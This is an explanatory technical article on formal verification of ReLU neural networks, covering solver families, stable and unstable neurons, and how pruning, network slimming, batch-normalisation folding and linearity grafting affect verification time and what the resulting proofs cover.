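# Pruning and Abstraction in Neural Network Verification: How Large Networks Are Made Small Enough to Check

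## What is verified, and why does network size matter?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given region. Testing can check only some of these infinitely many inputs. The usual early example is ACAS Xu, a prototype set of 45 small networks that tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several facts about these networks, including that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

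Network size is the main obstacle to verification. The ACAS Xu networks are tiny, with 300 neurons each, and the work needed for a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to shrink a network before verifying it. Pruning deletes parts of the network, while structural abstraction builds a smaller network such that a proof about it also holds for the original. Whether either method helps, and what the resulting proof establishes, depends on what verifiers check and which steps take the most time.

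### The verification query

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves the others unchanged. If Vᵢ is the vector of values in layer i, Wᵢ its weights and Bᵢ its biases, then Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), except that the last layer has no ReLU. A neuron is active if its input to ReLU is positive and inactive otherwise. It is linear in either state, since it outputs either that input or zero, so the difficulty of verification comes from the switch between the two.

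Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, write a verification query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is a network, P is an input condition and Q is an output condition. The verifier checks whether any input x satisfies P while the output N(x) satisfies Q. Q is the negation of the desired property, so if no such x exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x is a counterexample. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, follows the same convention. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe its specifications as definitions of counterexamples.

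Elboher and colleagues consider only networks with a single output y and conditions of the form y > c. This is less restrictive than it seems, because some conditions on several outputs can be rewritten in this form by adding neurons. For example, suppose Q is "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". We can add two neurons, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and let a new output y be their sum. Then y > 0 exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds, so this single-output condition is equivalent to Q.

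Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within distance ε of a given input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write this as argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x) for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, where argmax picks the class with the highest score. Distance usually means the largest change in any coordinate, so in an image every pixel may shift by up to ε at once. An input within this distance that changes the answer is called an adversarial example. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so to rate a whole network, researchers repeat the query over a test set and report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit.

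Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns a proof or a true counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", because it reasons about an enlarged set of possible outputs that is easier to compute than the exact one. If the enlarged set contains no violation, the property holds. If it contains one, the violation may be an output the network cannot produce. The enlargement can weaken the guarantee considerably. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured the true distance to the nearest adversarial example on small networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the best guarantee from the incomplete methods of the time was less than half that distance. Under a time limit, a complete verifier may also fail to return an answer.

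### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and the number of cases

Elboher and colleagues give the example of a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). If the property is that y never exceeds 3, then Q is y > 3.

Suppose first that x lies in [1, 2]. The first neuron's weighted sum, x, is always positive, and the second's, −x, is always negative. Both neurons are stable, meaning each stays in one state for every input in the query. The first outputs x and the second outputs zero, so y = x. A verifier can therefore prove that y is at most 2 without any search.

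Now let x lie in [−1, 2]. Both x and −x can take either sign, so both neurons are unstable. The crudest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of each neuron separately. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(−x) in [0, 1], so y is at most 2 + 2·1 = 4. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y stays below the threshold of 3. To reach 4, x would have to be 2 and −1 at the same time. We can prove the property by considering two cases separately. If x ≥ 0, then y = x ≤ 2. If x < 0, then y = −2x ≤ 2.

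Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the whole network is linear and the query becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. Thirty unstable neurons allow over a billion combinations, and an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, would allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all of them were unstable. These counts are upper limits. In the example, two unstable neurons give four combinations, but "both active" is impossible and "both inactive" can occur only at the single point x = 0. Good verifiers rely on eliminating impossible combinations.

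Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The 2017 proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that it guessed a violating input without showing that such an input can always be short enough to write down. Their corrected proof guesses the state of each neuron instead, which leaves only a linear program to solve.

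The result covers networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, and rational weights, where the input and output conditions are conjunctions of linear inequalities. The problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But Sälzer and Lange show that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, and without any ReLUs it is linear programming, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes.

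Verification can be hard even for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves hardness results with the input dimension as the parameter. Roughly, these results are strong evidence that the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs. All of these hardness results concern the worst case, and real queries are often much easier.

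### Three families of solver

Constraint solvers treat the query as a set of conditions and search for values that satisfy all of them. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output. It runs the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints, and temporarily lets the two variables disagree with the ReLU function. It repairs these disagreements one by one and splits a neuron into its two states only when repair keeps failing. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Reluplex's successor, Marabou, that first removes the ReLUs whose state it can determine during preprocessing. At each point in the search, it then minimises the total amount by which the current values violate the remaining ReLU constraints, and splits the neuron with the largest effect on that total. Marabou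 can also produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate checker confirms.

Mixed-integer programming hands the query to a general optimiser. MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, encodes an unstable neuron with weighted sum x between l and u, and output y, by means of a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

The first and third conditions force y = 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y = x when a = 1. A stable neuron needs no switch, so the tool tightens l and u beforehand. It uses fast interval arithmetic first, then slower linear programs only where the sign of x is still undetermined. The method is complete, and its running time is exponential in the number of unstable neurons, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

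Bound propagation with branch and bound starts with approximate bounds and refines them only when needed. It replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one above the function and one below, and substitutes backwards from the output until a linear function of the input bounds the result. In the example on [−1, 2], the upper lines are ⅔(x + 1) for ReLU(x) and ⅓(2 − x) for ReLU(−x). Adding the first to twice the second cancels x and gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum, so no split is needed. The bound is rarely exact in larger networks, because slack in early layers loosens the bounds in later ones. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases and computes new bounds for each. The answer is exact once no unstable neurons remain.

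α,β-CROWN is the leading tool of this kind, and according to Le and Cao it won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and the tool tunes them for the tightest one. The β stands for multipliers that carry the knowledge gained from a split ("this neuron is active here") into the bound, which earlier bound propagation could not do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found this up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs, largely because it runs well on graphics processors.

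The families borrow from each other. Marabou runs a CROWN-type analysis at every new search state and has an optional mixed-integer mode, while α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Unstable neurons slow all of them down. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with identical architectures and 4,804 ReLUs each, trained by different methods. One had 121 unstable neurons on an average query and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network ten times larger, with 48,064 ReLUs but only 312 unstable ones, took 46 seconds, and one with just 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. Instability doesn't fully explain the difference between these last two, because the verifier could also rule out about seven of the nine wrong digits in advance in the larger network and none in the smaller one. Still, neuron count would have been a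 poor predictor of how long each network took to verify.

### Replacements and stand-ins

Tjeng and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that sparser networks might be easier to verify, and Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) pursued the idea in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Weight pruning sets individual connection weights to zero, which keeps the neurons but gives the solver fewer terms to handle. Neuron pruning removes whole neurons, or whole channels in a convolutional network, with all their connections. Network slimming is a form of neuron pruning that chooses what to remove based on scale factors learned during training. Structural abstraction also reduces the number of neurons, usually by merging several into one, but it chooses the new weights so that results about the small network transfer to the original.

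The word "abstraction" has a second use in this field. Abstract interpretation leaves the network unchanged and computes a set that encloses every value the network can take on a given set of inputs. The interval calculation that gave y ≤ 4 was the simplest form of abstract interpretation. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstraction-based" for verifiers that enclose values in this way, whereas Elboher and colleagues use it for merging neurons. Both techniques over-approximate, and a verifier can enclose the values of a merged network, but only structural abstraction, the merging of neurons, makes the network smaller.

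Pruning and structural abstraction differ most in what their proofs cover. A proof about a pruned network applies only to that network, unless there is a further result, such as a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. Duong and colleagues point out that methods that modify a network to gain stable neurons do not verify the original. In the two-neuron example with x in [−1, 1], deleting the second neuron leaves y = ReLU(x). The pruned network's output never exceeds 1, so y ≤ 1.5 is easy to prove, but the original network violates that bound because it outputs 2 at x = −1.

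These concerns don't apply if the pruned network is the one deployed, because the proof is then about the network in use. But if the original stays in use, agreement between the two on the test set doesn't justify relying on the proof. Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of 100 test inputs that α,β-CROWN could prove robust at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may reflect the five-minute time limit rather than real fragility, but either way, a proof for one network can't be assumed to hold for another with nearly the same accuracy.

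A sound abstraction is a network used only for verification, built so that a proof about it also covers the original. Elboher and colleagues require the abstract network's output to be at least as large as the original's on every input, so if the abstract output never exceeds c, neither does the original's. For the example on [−1, 1], the single neuron ReLU(1.5 − 0.5x) meets that requirement. Its output never exceeds 2, so the original's doesn't either.

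The guarantee holds in only one direction, so a property that fails on the abstract network may still hold on the original. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 for x in [0, 1]. The original satisfies it, since y = x on that interval. At x = 0, however, the abstract network outputs 1.5, while the original outputs 0. The verifier returns x = 0 as a counterexample, but it is spurious because it violates the property only on the abstract network. The verifier therefore still has not determined whether the original satisfies the property.

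## Does pruning let a verifier finish?

Deploying the pruned network avoids spurious counterexamples, but pruning helps verification only if it also makes the query solvable in reasonable time. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues tested this in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), using two pruning methods and three verifiers. They trained small image classifiers, pruned them, rewrote them in a form the verifiers accept, and counted how many robustness queries each verifier could solve.

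### How network slimming chooses what to remove

Their neuron-pruning method was network slimming, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, introduced to make image classifiers cheaper to store and run. Slimming relies on batch normalisation, a step that most modern convolutional networks apply to a layer's weighted sums. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean μ of the weighted sum z and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale factor γ and adds a learned shift β:

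ẑ = (z − μ) / √(σ² + δ), output = γẑ + β.

Here σ² is the variance of z, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because ẑ has roughly the same spread for every neuron, γ indicates how strongly a neuron responds to the input. If γ = 0, the neuron passes the constant β to its ReLU for every input.

Ordinary training spreads the scale factors fairly evenly, so there is no obvious group to remove. Liu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

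L = Σ l(f(x, W), y) + λ Σ |γ|.

The first sum is the usual error over the training examples, and the second is a penalty that adds up the absolute values of all the scale factors. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. A penalty on absolute values, known as an L1 penalty, pushes each factor toward zero with the same force however small the factor is, whereas the push from a penalty on squares weakens as the factor shrinks. Only factors that reduce the error enough to offset the penalty stay large.

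After training, the method ranks the factors across the whole network and removes the neurons or channels whose factors fall below a chosen percentile. At the 70th percentile, for example, it removes the 70% with the smallest factors. This may lower accuracy, so further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the remaining weights. The cycle can then repeat on the smaller network.

The penalty needs batch normalisation to work. Without it, training could shrink a neuron's scale factor γ and enlarge its incoming weights in proportion, which would lower the penalty without changing the network's behaviour. Batch normalisation cancels this enlargement, so a small γ means a weak response.

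Liu and colleagues tried the method mainly on large convolutional networks, but they also slimmed a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons. A single threshold for the whole network sometimes deleted an entire layer, so they instead removed 80% of the neurons in each hidden layer, leaving 100 and 60. Test error rose only from 1.43% to 1.49%. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) presents a later variant that applies soft thresholding after each round of gradient descent. This moves every scale factor toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any factor already within that amount of zero to exactly zero.

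The other method in the 2020 study was weight pruning. Its usual version, magnitude pruning, zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It can often remove a large share of the weights with little loss of accuracy, because it can target the least important connections anywhere in a layer. Xiao and colleagues had already used weight sparsity in 2018, together with training for stable neurons.

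### Folding batch normalisation into the weights

Slimming leaves batch-normalisation steps in the network, but many verifiers are designed only for weighted sums and ReLUs. During training, the mean μ and variance σ² change with every batch. After training they are constant, so batch normalisation is a linear function, as Tjeng and colleagues note, and we can merge it with the weighted sum before it.

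Write s for √(σ² + δ). If a neuron's weighted sum is z = wx + b, then

γ(wx + b − μ)/s + β = (γ/s)·w x + [γ(b − μ)/s + β].

The right-hand side is again a weighted sum, with weights w′ = (γ/s)·w and bias b′ = γ(b − μ)/s + β. Replacing w and b with w′ and b′ removes the normalisation step and leaves the network's output the same for every input, apart from rounding. A proof about the folded network's outputs therefore also applies to the pruned network.

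For example, take a neuron with z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, μ = 3, s = 2, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Folding gives 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.3. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, the original sum is 7, which normalises to 2 and then becomes 0.5·2 + 0.2 = 1.2. The folded sum is also 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2.

The penalty on γ can make a neuron stable before anything has been removed. If x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], the same neuron's folded sum lies between −0.55 and 0.2, so the neuron is unstable. If training had pushed γ down to 0.01, the folded sum would lie between 0.185 and 0.2, and the neuron would be stably active.

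### The 2020 experiment

Guidotti and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format. On each dataset they trained two fully connected networks, one with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons and one with 128, 64 and 32. They applied both pruning methods at three strengths. The queries tested local robustness at ε = 0.1 for 20 images, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. They gave Marabou 19 queries.

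The three verifiers were Marabou, a constraint solver; MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming; and ERAN, from ETH Zurich. ERAN builds on a method that *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes as combining scalable over-approximation with exact linear and mixed-integer programming. ERAN also has an incomplete mode, which uses over-approximation alone.

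On the smaller MNIST network, none of the verifiers solved a single query before pruning. The strongest pruning changed that considerably:

| Verifier | Queries | Solved, unpruned | Solved, strong weight pruning | Solved, strong neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 19 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| MIPVerify | 20 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| ERAN | 20 | 0 | 14 | 20 |

Across the three tools, the number of queries finished rose from 0 of 59 to 27 with strong weight pruning and to 54 with strong neuron pruning. Removing neurons worked better than removing weights for all three tools.

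Strong neuron pruning also reduced accuracy. When it cut the hidden neurons from 112 to 27, the share of misclassified digits rose from 1.8% to 4.9%. Liu and colleagues had lost almost no accuracy on MNIST, but their network started with 800 hidden neurons and still had 160 after slimming, so it had many more to spare than a network that started with 112.

Milder pruning of the larger network almost never helped, apparently because it left too many neurons. The larger network has 224 hidden neurons, so removing half would leave 112, as many as the smaller network had when no verifier could solve any of its queries. Pruning has to shrink a network to a size the verifier can handle, and pruning less than that may save work without producing an answer.

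### Why constraint solvers gain most from removing neurons

In the mixed-integer formulation used in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning* (Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi, 2023), a layer with n inputs and m neurons needs m binary variables, n + 2m continuous variables and 3m constraints. Deleting a neuron removes its binary variable, continuous variables and constraints, whereas setting a weight to zero removes only one term from one constraint.

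The switches matter most because, in the worst case, removing an unstable neuron halves the number of cases (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). If all 112 hidden neurons were unstable, they would allow at most about 5 × 10³³ combinations of states, while 27 would allow at most about 134 million. Removing a neuron that was already stable does not reduce the number of cases. Slimming was designed for a very different kind of saving. When Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the channels from a large image classifier, the time to process a batch of images fell from 9 to 5 milliseconds. Cacciola and colleagues also note that pruning gives a linear reduction in the computation needed to run a network, but can give an exponential reduction in the computation needed to solve the mixed-integer program.

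Weight pruning leaves the neurons in place, but it still helped all three tools solve more queries. One reason is that sparser constraints make each linear program faster to solve. Another is that removing weights can narrow the range of a neuron's weighted sum. If every input to a neuron can shift by up to ε, its weighted sum can shift by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Zeroing weights lowers that limit, so some neurons may become stable. But the effect is limited because magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the sum.

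Cacciola and colleagues add a practical reason to prefer removing whole neurons. Gurobi, the commercial optimiser they used, detects when a block of constraints encodes a neural network and tightens the bounds on its neurons. A network with fewer neurons keeps the usual layered form, but they expect scattered zeros to prevent Gurobi from detecting that form and tightening the bounds.

ERAN's incomplete mode, by contrast, gained more from weight pruning than from neuron pruning. Strong weight pruning cut its time from 2.12 to 0.23 seconds, and neuron pruning cut it to 0.40 seconds. This mode passes an enclosure of the possible values through the network once, without splitting any neuron into cases. Its running time therefore depends mainly on the number of multiplications, and a zero weight needs none. In the smaller network, which has one input for each of MNIST's 784 pixels, about 95% of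 the weights lie between the pixels and the first hidden layer. Weight pruning can remove many of these weights while keeping every neuron in that layer.

Saving under two seconds matters much less than getting an answer where there was none. Over-approximation already handled far larger networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, reports that DeepZ, an earlier verifier from the ETH group, achieved a verified accuracy of 97% at ε = 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average. Running an incomplete method faster doesn't settle the queries it leaves undecided.

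### What the counts leave open

Guidotti and colleagues also had some success with networks that they had trained for sparsity but not yet pruned, even though these still had all their neurons. A possible reason, illustrated by the folded neuron with γ = 0.01, is that a small scale factor narrows the range of the weighted sum, which can make a neuron stable.

The main result is harder to interpret because the study changed λ along with the pruning rate, so networks that lost different numbers of neurons were also trained differently. Some of the gain from "strong neuron pruning" may come from the penalty rather than from removing neurons. Separating the two effects would require holding λ fixed and varying only the share of neurons removed.

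Some queries in this study went unsolved because the solver encountered an ill-conditioned matrix, in which tiny rounding errors can produce large errors in the solution, and not because time ran out. Folding may contribute to the problem because it multiplies each neuron's weights by γ/s, and slimming drives many of the γ values close to zero. A network trained for sparsity but not yet pruned can therefore mix ordinary coefficients with extremely small ones. Removing the neurons with the smallest γ values should help, as should tightening the bounds on the rest, which Tjeng and colleagues credit with much better numerical conditioning in MIPVerify.

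With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel shift by a tenth of the full range, which makes many neurons unstable. Recent tests on small MNIST networks often use much smaller regions. *SART* (2026) reports results at ε between 0.015 and 0.019. Even at those values, PRIMA, an established incomplete verifier, left 29 of 100 queries undecided on a network with five layers of 50 neurons. All three tools therefore failed on the unpruned 112-neuron network in 2020 partly because the query was demanding, and their failure doesn't show that networks of that size were generally too hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues had already settled robustness at the same ε for every test image on a much larger MNIST classifier, but they had trained that one to be robust.

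The counts also don't measure robustness. A complete verifier also finishes when it finds a counterexample, which can be much faster than completing a proof. Pruning could therefore, in principle, help a verifier finish by making the network easier to fool. Ruling this out would require measuring verified accuracy.

Twenty images are enough to show a jump from 0 to 16 or more solved queries, but too few to measure small differences between methods. Each setting also used only one trained network, and Le and Cao found that the share of provably robust images can vary enormously with the random seed. The ranking of neuron pruning above weight pruning is more reliable than any single number because it held for three quite different solvers.

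Verifiers have improved since 2020. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an earlier version on a set of hard queries, with a time limit of about an hour. The new version found counterexamples in 2.6, 13 and 300 seconds on three queries that the old one couldn't settle within the limit, although the old version did better on at least one other. The solved counts from 2020 reflect the tools of that year. Researchers have since tried slimming with the stronger β-CROWN.

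### The same effect in a commercial solver

Cacciola and colleagues tested the same basic idea with Gurobi and a different form of neuron pruning. They trained with a penalty that shrinks all the weights of a neuron together, deleted the neurons whose weights all fell below a threshold, and fine-tuned the network for ten more rounds. For each architecture, they trained three unpruned and three pruned MNIST networks and gave Gurobi 1,800 seconds to search for an adversarial example within a fixed distance of an image.

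With two hidden layers of 200 neurons, two of the three unpruned networks hit the time limit, and the third took 782 seconds. The pruned networks, which kept about half their neurons and still had about 98% accuracy, took between 19 and 28 seconds. With six layers of 100 neurons, two unpruned networks took 475 and 818 seconds and the third timed out, while the pruned networks took 44 to 231 seconds. None of the completed searches found an adversarial example, so these times are for full proofs, whereas a solved query in the 2020 study could have been either a proof or a counterexample.

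Pruning produced the exponential saving in some cases but not in others. With two layers of 100 neurons, it cut the running time from 35–39 seconds to 16–18, but Gurobi explored about 3,000 branches both before and after pruning, so the time fell because each step took less time. In the larger networks, the number of branches could fall sharply. With two layers of 200 neurons, the two unpruned searches that timed out had each explored over 400,000 branches, compared with 3,000 to 3,600 after pruning. With six layers of 100, the unpruned search that timed out had explored almost 800,000, compared with about 3,200 to 11,400 after pruning.

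Training a smaller network from the start gave most of the speedup that pruning did. The pruned versions of the larger network had about 200 hidden neurons, the same number as the unpruned network with two layers of 100. That unpruned network took 35 to 39 seconds to verify and was 97.8% to 98.0% accurate. The pruned networks were somewhat faster to verify and slightly more accurate, at 98.0% to 98.1%.

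### Using a pruned network to attack the original

When Cacciola and colleagues allowed a larger distance, every network had adversarial examples, and pruning also helped find them. Gurobi found none in 1,800 seconds on any of the three unpruned six-layer networks, but found one in 8 to 130 seconds on the pruned versions. Every adversarial example found on a pruned network in these tests also fooled an unpruned network with the same starting architecture.

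Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, turned this into a method for a network that is already fixed. They prune a copy of the network and use Gurobi to search the copy for adversarial examples. They test each candidate on the original network and stop the search when the original also scores the chosen wrong class above the correct one. They tried this on 160 problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using networks with two or four layers of 32 or 64 neurons and a 300-second limit.

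In Pham and colleagues' tests, the better pruning method depended on how much of the network was removed. With half of each layer removed and no fine-tuning, searching the pruned copy was faster than searching the original on 79% of problems for neuron pruning and 71% for weight pruning. With 90% removed, the figures were 73% and 93%. Neuron pruning also led to more timeouts at every pruning level. These results are consistent with the 2020 study because the tasks differ. Guidotti and colleagues needed a pruned network that was accurate and easy to verify, but it could otherwise differ from the original. Pham and colleagues needed a copy with the same weak points as the original, and deleting most of the neurons makes the copy too different.

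Fine-tuning shows the same difference. It is a standard part of slimming a network for use, because the network must recover its accuracy, but it can make a copy less useful for an attack. After 90% neuron pruning, fine-tuning lowered the share of problems on which the copy was faster from 73% to 49%. Pham and colleagues suggest that it moves the copy too far from the original. Copies that had only been weight-pruned were useful even when their accuracy had fallen almost to that of random guessing. Fine-tuning did improve the results for heavily weight-pruned copies, but counting the time it took, searching the original directly was generally faster.

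The method can show that the original network is not robust, but it can't prove that the network is robust, because a proof about the pruned copy doesn't carry over to the original.

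## Does speed come from fewer neurons or from stable ones?

Neuron pruning removes both stable and unstable neurons, so a faster proof afterwards doesn't show which removals helped. Xiao and colleagues argue that stability matters most. They expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable. A verifier has to consider both states only for unstable neurons, so the larger network allows at most 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10³⁰, while the smaller one allows up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

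Stable neurons still require computation. They add terms to the linear programs, and the verifier has to bound each neuron's weighted sum to determine whether the neuron is stable.

### Four stages of training on one architecture

Xiao and colleagues measured these effects on MNIST at ε = 0.1, using MIPVerify and a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, and then added three techniques one at a time.

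The first method was an L1 penalty on the weights. The second, small-weight pruning, set every weight below 0.001 in size to zero. The third, ReLU pruning, counted how often each ReLU was active on the training images. It replaced ReLUs active on fewer than 10% of the images with zero, and those inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity function, which always passes on the weighted sum. Both replacements made the neuron linear, so it no longer needed a case split.

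| Training | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 21.99 s |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.71 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.43 s |

The solve times in the first row aren't directly comparable with the others. The first network was tested on only the first 100 test images, with a limit of an hour per image, while the others were tested on all 10,000, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The averages count each timeout at the full limit, so the 77 timeouts in the first row account for about 2,770 seconds of its 2,970-second average. In the other rows a timeout counts as only 120 seconds, so the true speedup could be larger or smaller than the ratio of the averages. But verification clearly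 became much easier, since verified accuracy rose from 19% to over 90% with a time limit thirty times shorter.

The L1 penalty made the weights sparser and also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons, so its gain could come from either change. Small-weight pruning comes much closer to isolating the effect of sparsity, because it left the number of unstable neurons almost the same. It still halved the mean solve time and raised verified accuracy by seven points. It also shortened the build step, in which MIPVerify bounds the neurons and sets up the optimisation problem, from 79 to 19 seconds. ReLU pruning then cut both the number of unstable neurons and the mean solve time by about 45%. The small-weight pruning results show that sparsity helps even when stability hardly changes, although the L1 penalty had already removed most of the unstable neurons.

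### A training loss for stability

Xiao and colleagues next trained the network to have fewer unstable neurons. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's weighted sum over the allowed inputs. The neuron is stable if l and u have the same sign, so sign(l)·sign(u) is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one (leaving aside bounds of exactly zero). Training minimises a loss, so the natural term to add is −sign(l)·sign(u). This function is flat everywhere except where it jumps, however, so its gradient gives training no direction. They therefore used a smooth approximation:

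−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is positive for a stable neuron and negative for an unstable one, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. A stable neuron with l = 1 and u = 2 has a loss of −tanh(1 + 2) ≈ −0.995, while an unstable neuron with l = −1 and u = 2 has a loss of −tanh(1 − 2) ≈ 0.762. Training can lower the second neuron's loss by raising l or lowering u, and the neuron becomes stable once either bound crosses zero. The loss changes fastest with l·u near l·u = −1 and barely changes when the range is very wide. At l = −3 and u = 3, for example, it is within a millionth of its maximum.

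The bounds must be quick to compute because training recomputes them constantly. Plain interval arithmetic is fast but labels too many neurons unstable. Xiao and colleagues improved it by keeping the linear formulas of neurons that are always active, so that matching terms can cancel. Suppose z lies in [0, 1] and two always-active neurons output z + 2 and 2 − z. Their sum is 4, but plain interval arithmetic puts it between 3 and 5. In the third layer of the MNIST network, the verifier's bounds left 32 unstable neurons on average, compared with 43 for the improved method and 70 for the plain one. Both interval methods can label a stable neuron unstable but never the reverse, so the loss covers every neuron that is really unstable.

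On MNIST at ε = 0.1, adding this loss reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 278 to 101 and the mean solve time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, a 13-fold speedup. Verified accuracy rose from 91.58% to 94.33%, while test accuracy fell from 98.94% to 98.68%. The speedup was about 8-fold at ε = 0.2 and 4-fold at ε = 0.3, and test accuracy fell by less than half a point in each case. These solve times exclude the build step. With that step included, the total time at ε = 0.1 fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, and the speedup ranged from 2.4-fold to 3-fold across the three settings.

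The loss of accuracy was much larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, verified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images that the network still classified correctly under a strong attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%. The new network was probably less robust than the old one, even though the verifier could prove robustness for more images.

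Xiao and colleagues also trained a network with 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many, using the same loss. At ε = 0.1 it had about 120 unstable neurons, and its mean solve time on the first 1,000 images was 0.27 seconds, slightly less than the small network's. The extra neurons therefore did not slow this verifier's search, but they did lengthen its build step from 5 seconds to 157.

The number of unstable neurons is still an imperfect guide to search time. The CIFAR-10 network trained for stability at ε = 8/255 had 54 unstable neurons and a mean solve time of 22 seconds, compared with half a second for the MNIST network, which had 101. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some queries took a long time despite having few unstable neurons, but they did not determine why.

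### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

ReLU pruning can replace a ReLU only with zero or the identity. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allows any straight line ax + b and lets training choose the slope a and intercept b for each neuron. Deleting a neuron is the special case in which both are zero. Grafting doesn't reduce the number of neurons or the computation needed to run the network, so it tests whether linearity alone can make verification easier.

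They rank the neurons of an adversarially trained network by how many images make each neuron unstable and, separately, by how much it matters to the network's output, which they estimate from gradients. They select neurons that are often unstable but matter little, replace their ReLUs with lines, and train the whole network for another 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They then run α,β-CROWN on the first 1,000 test images with a limit of 300 seconds each. As with pruning, the proofs apply only to the modified network.

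Grafting half the neurons produced these results:

| Dataset and network | ε | Verified accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 0.1 | 0.1% → 82.3% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 7 layers | 2/255 | 16.7% → 57.8% | 89.7% → 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 2/255 | 37.4% → 50.4% | 80.0% → 74.1% |
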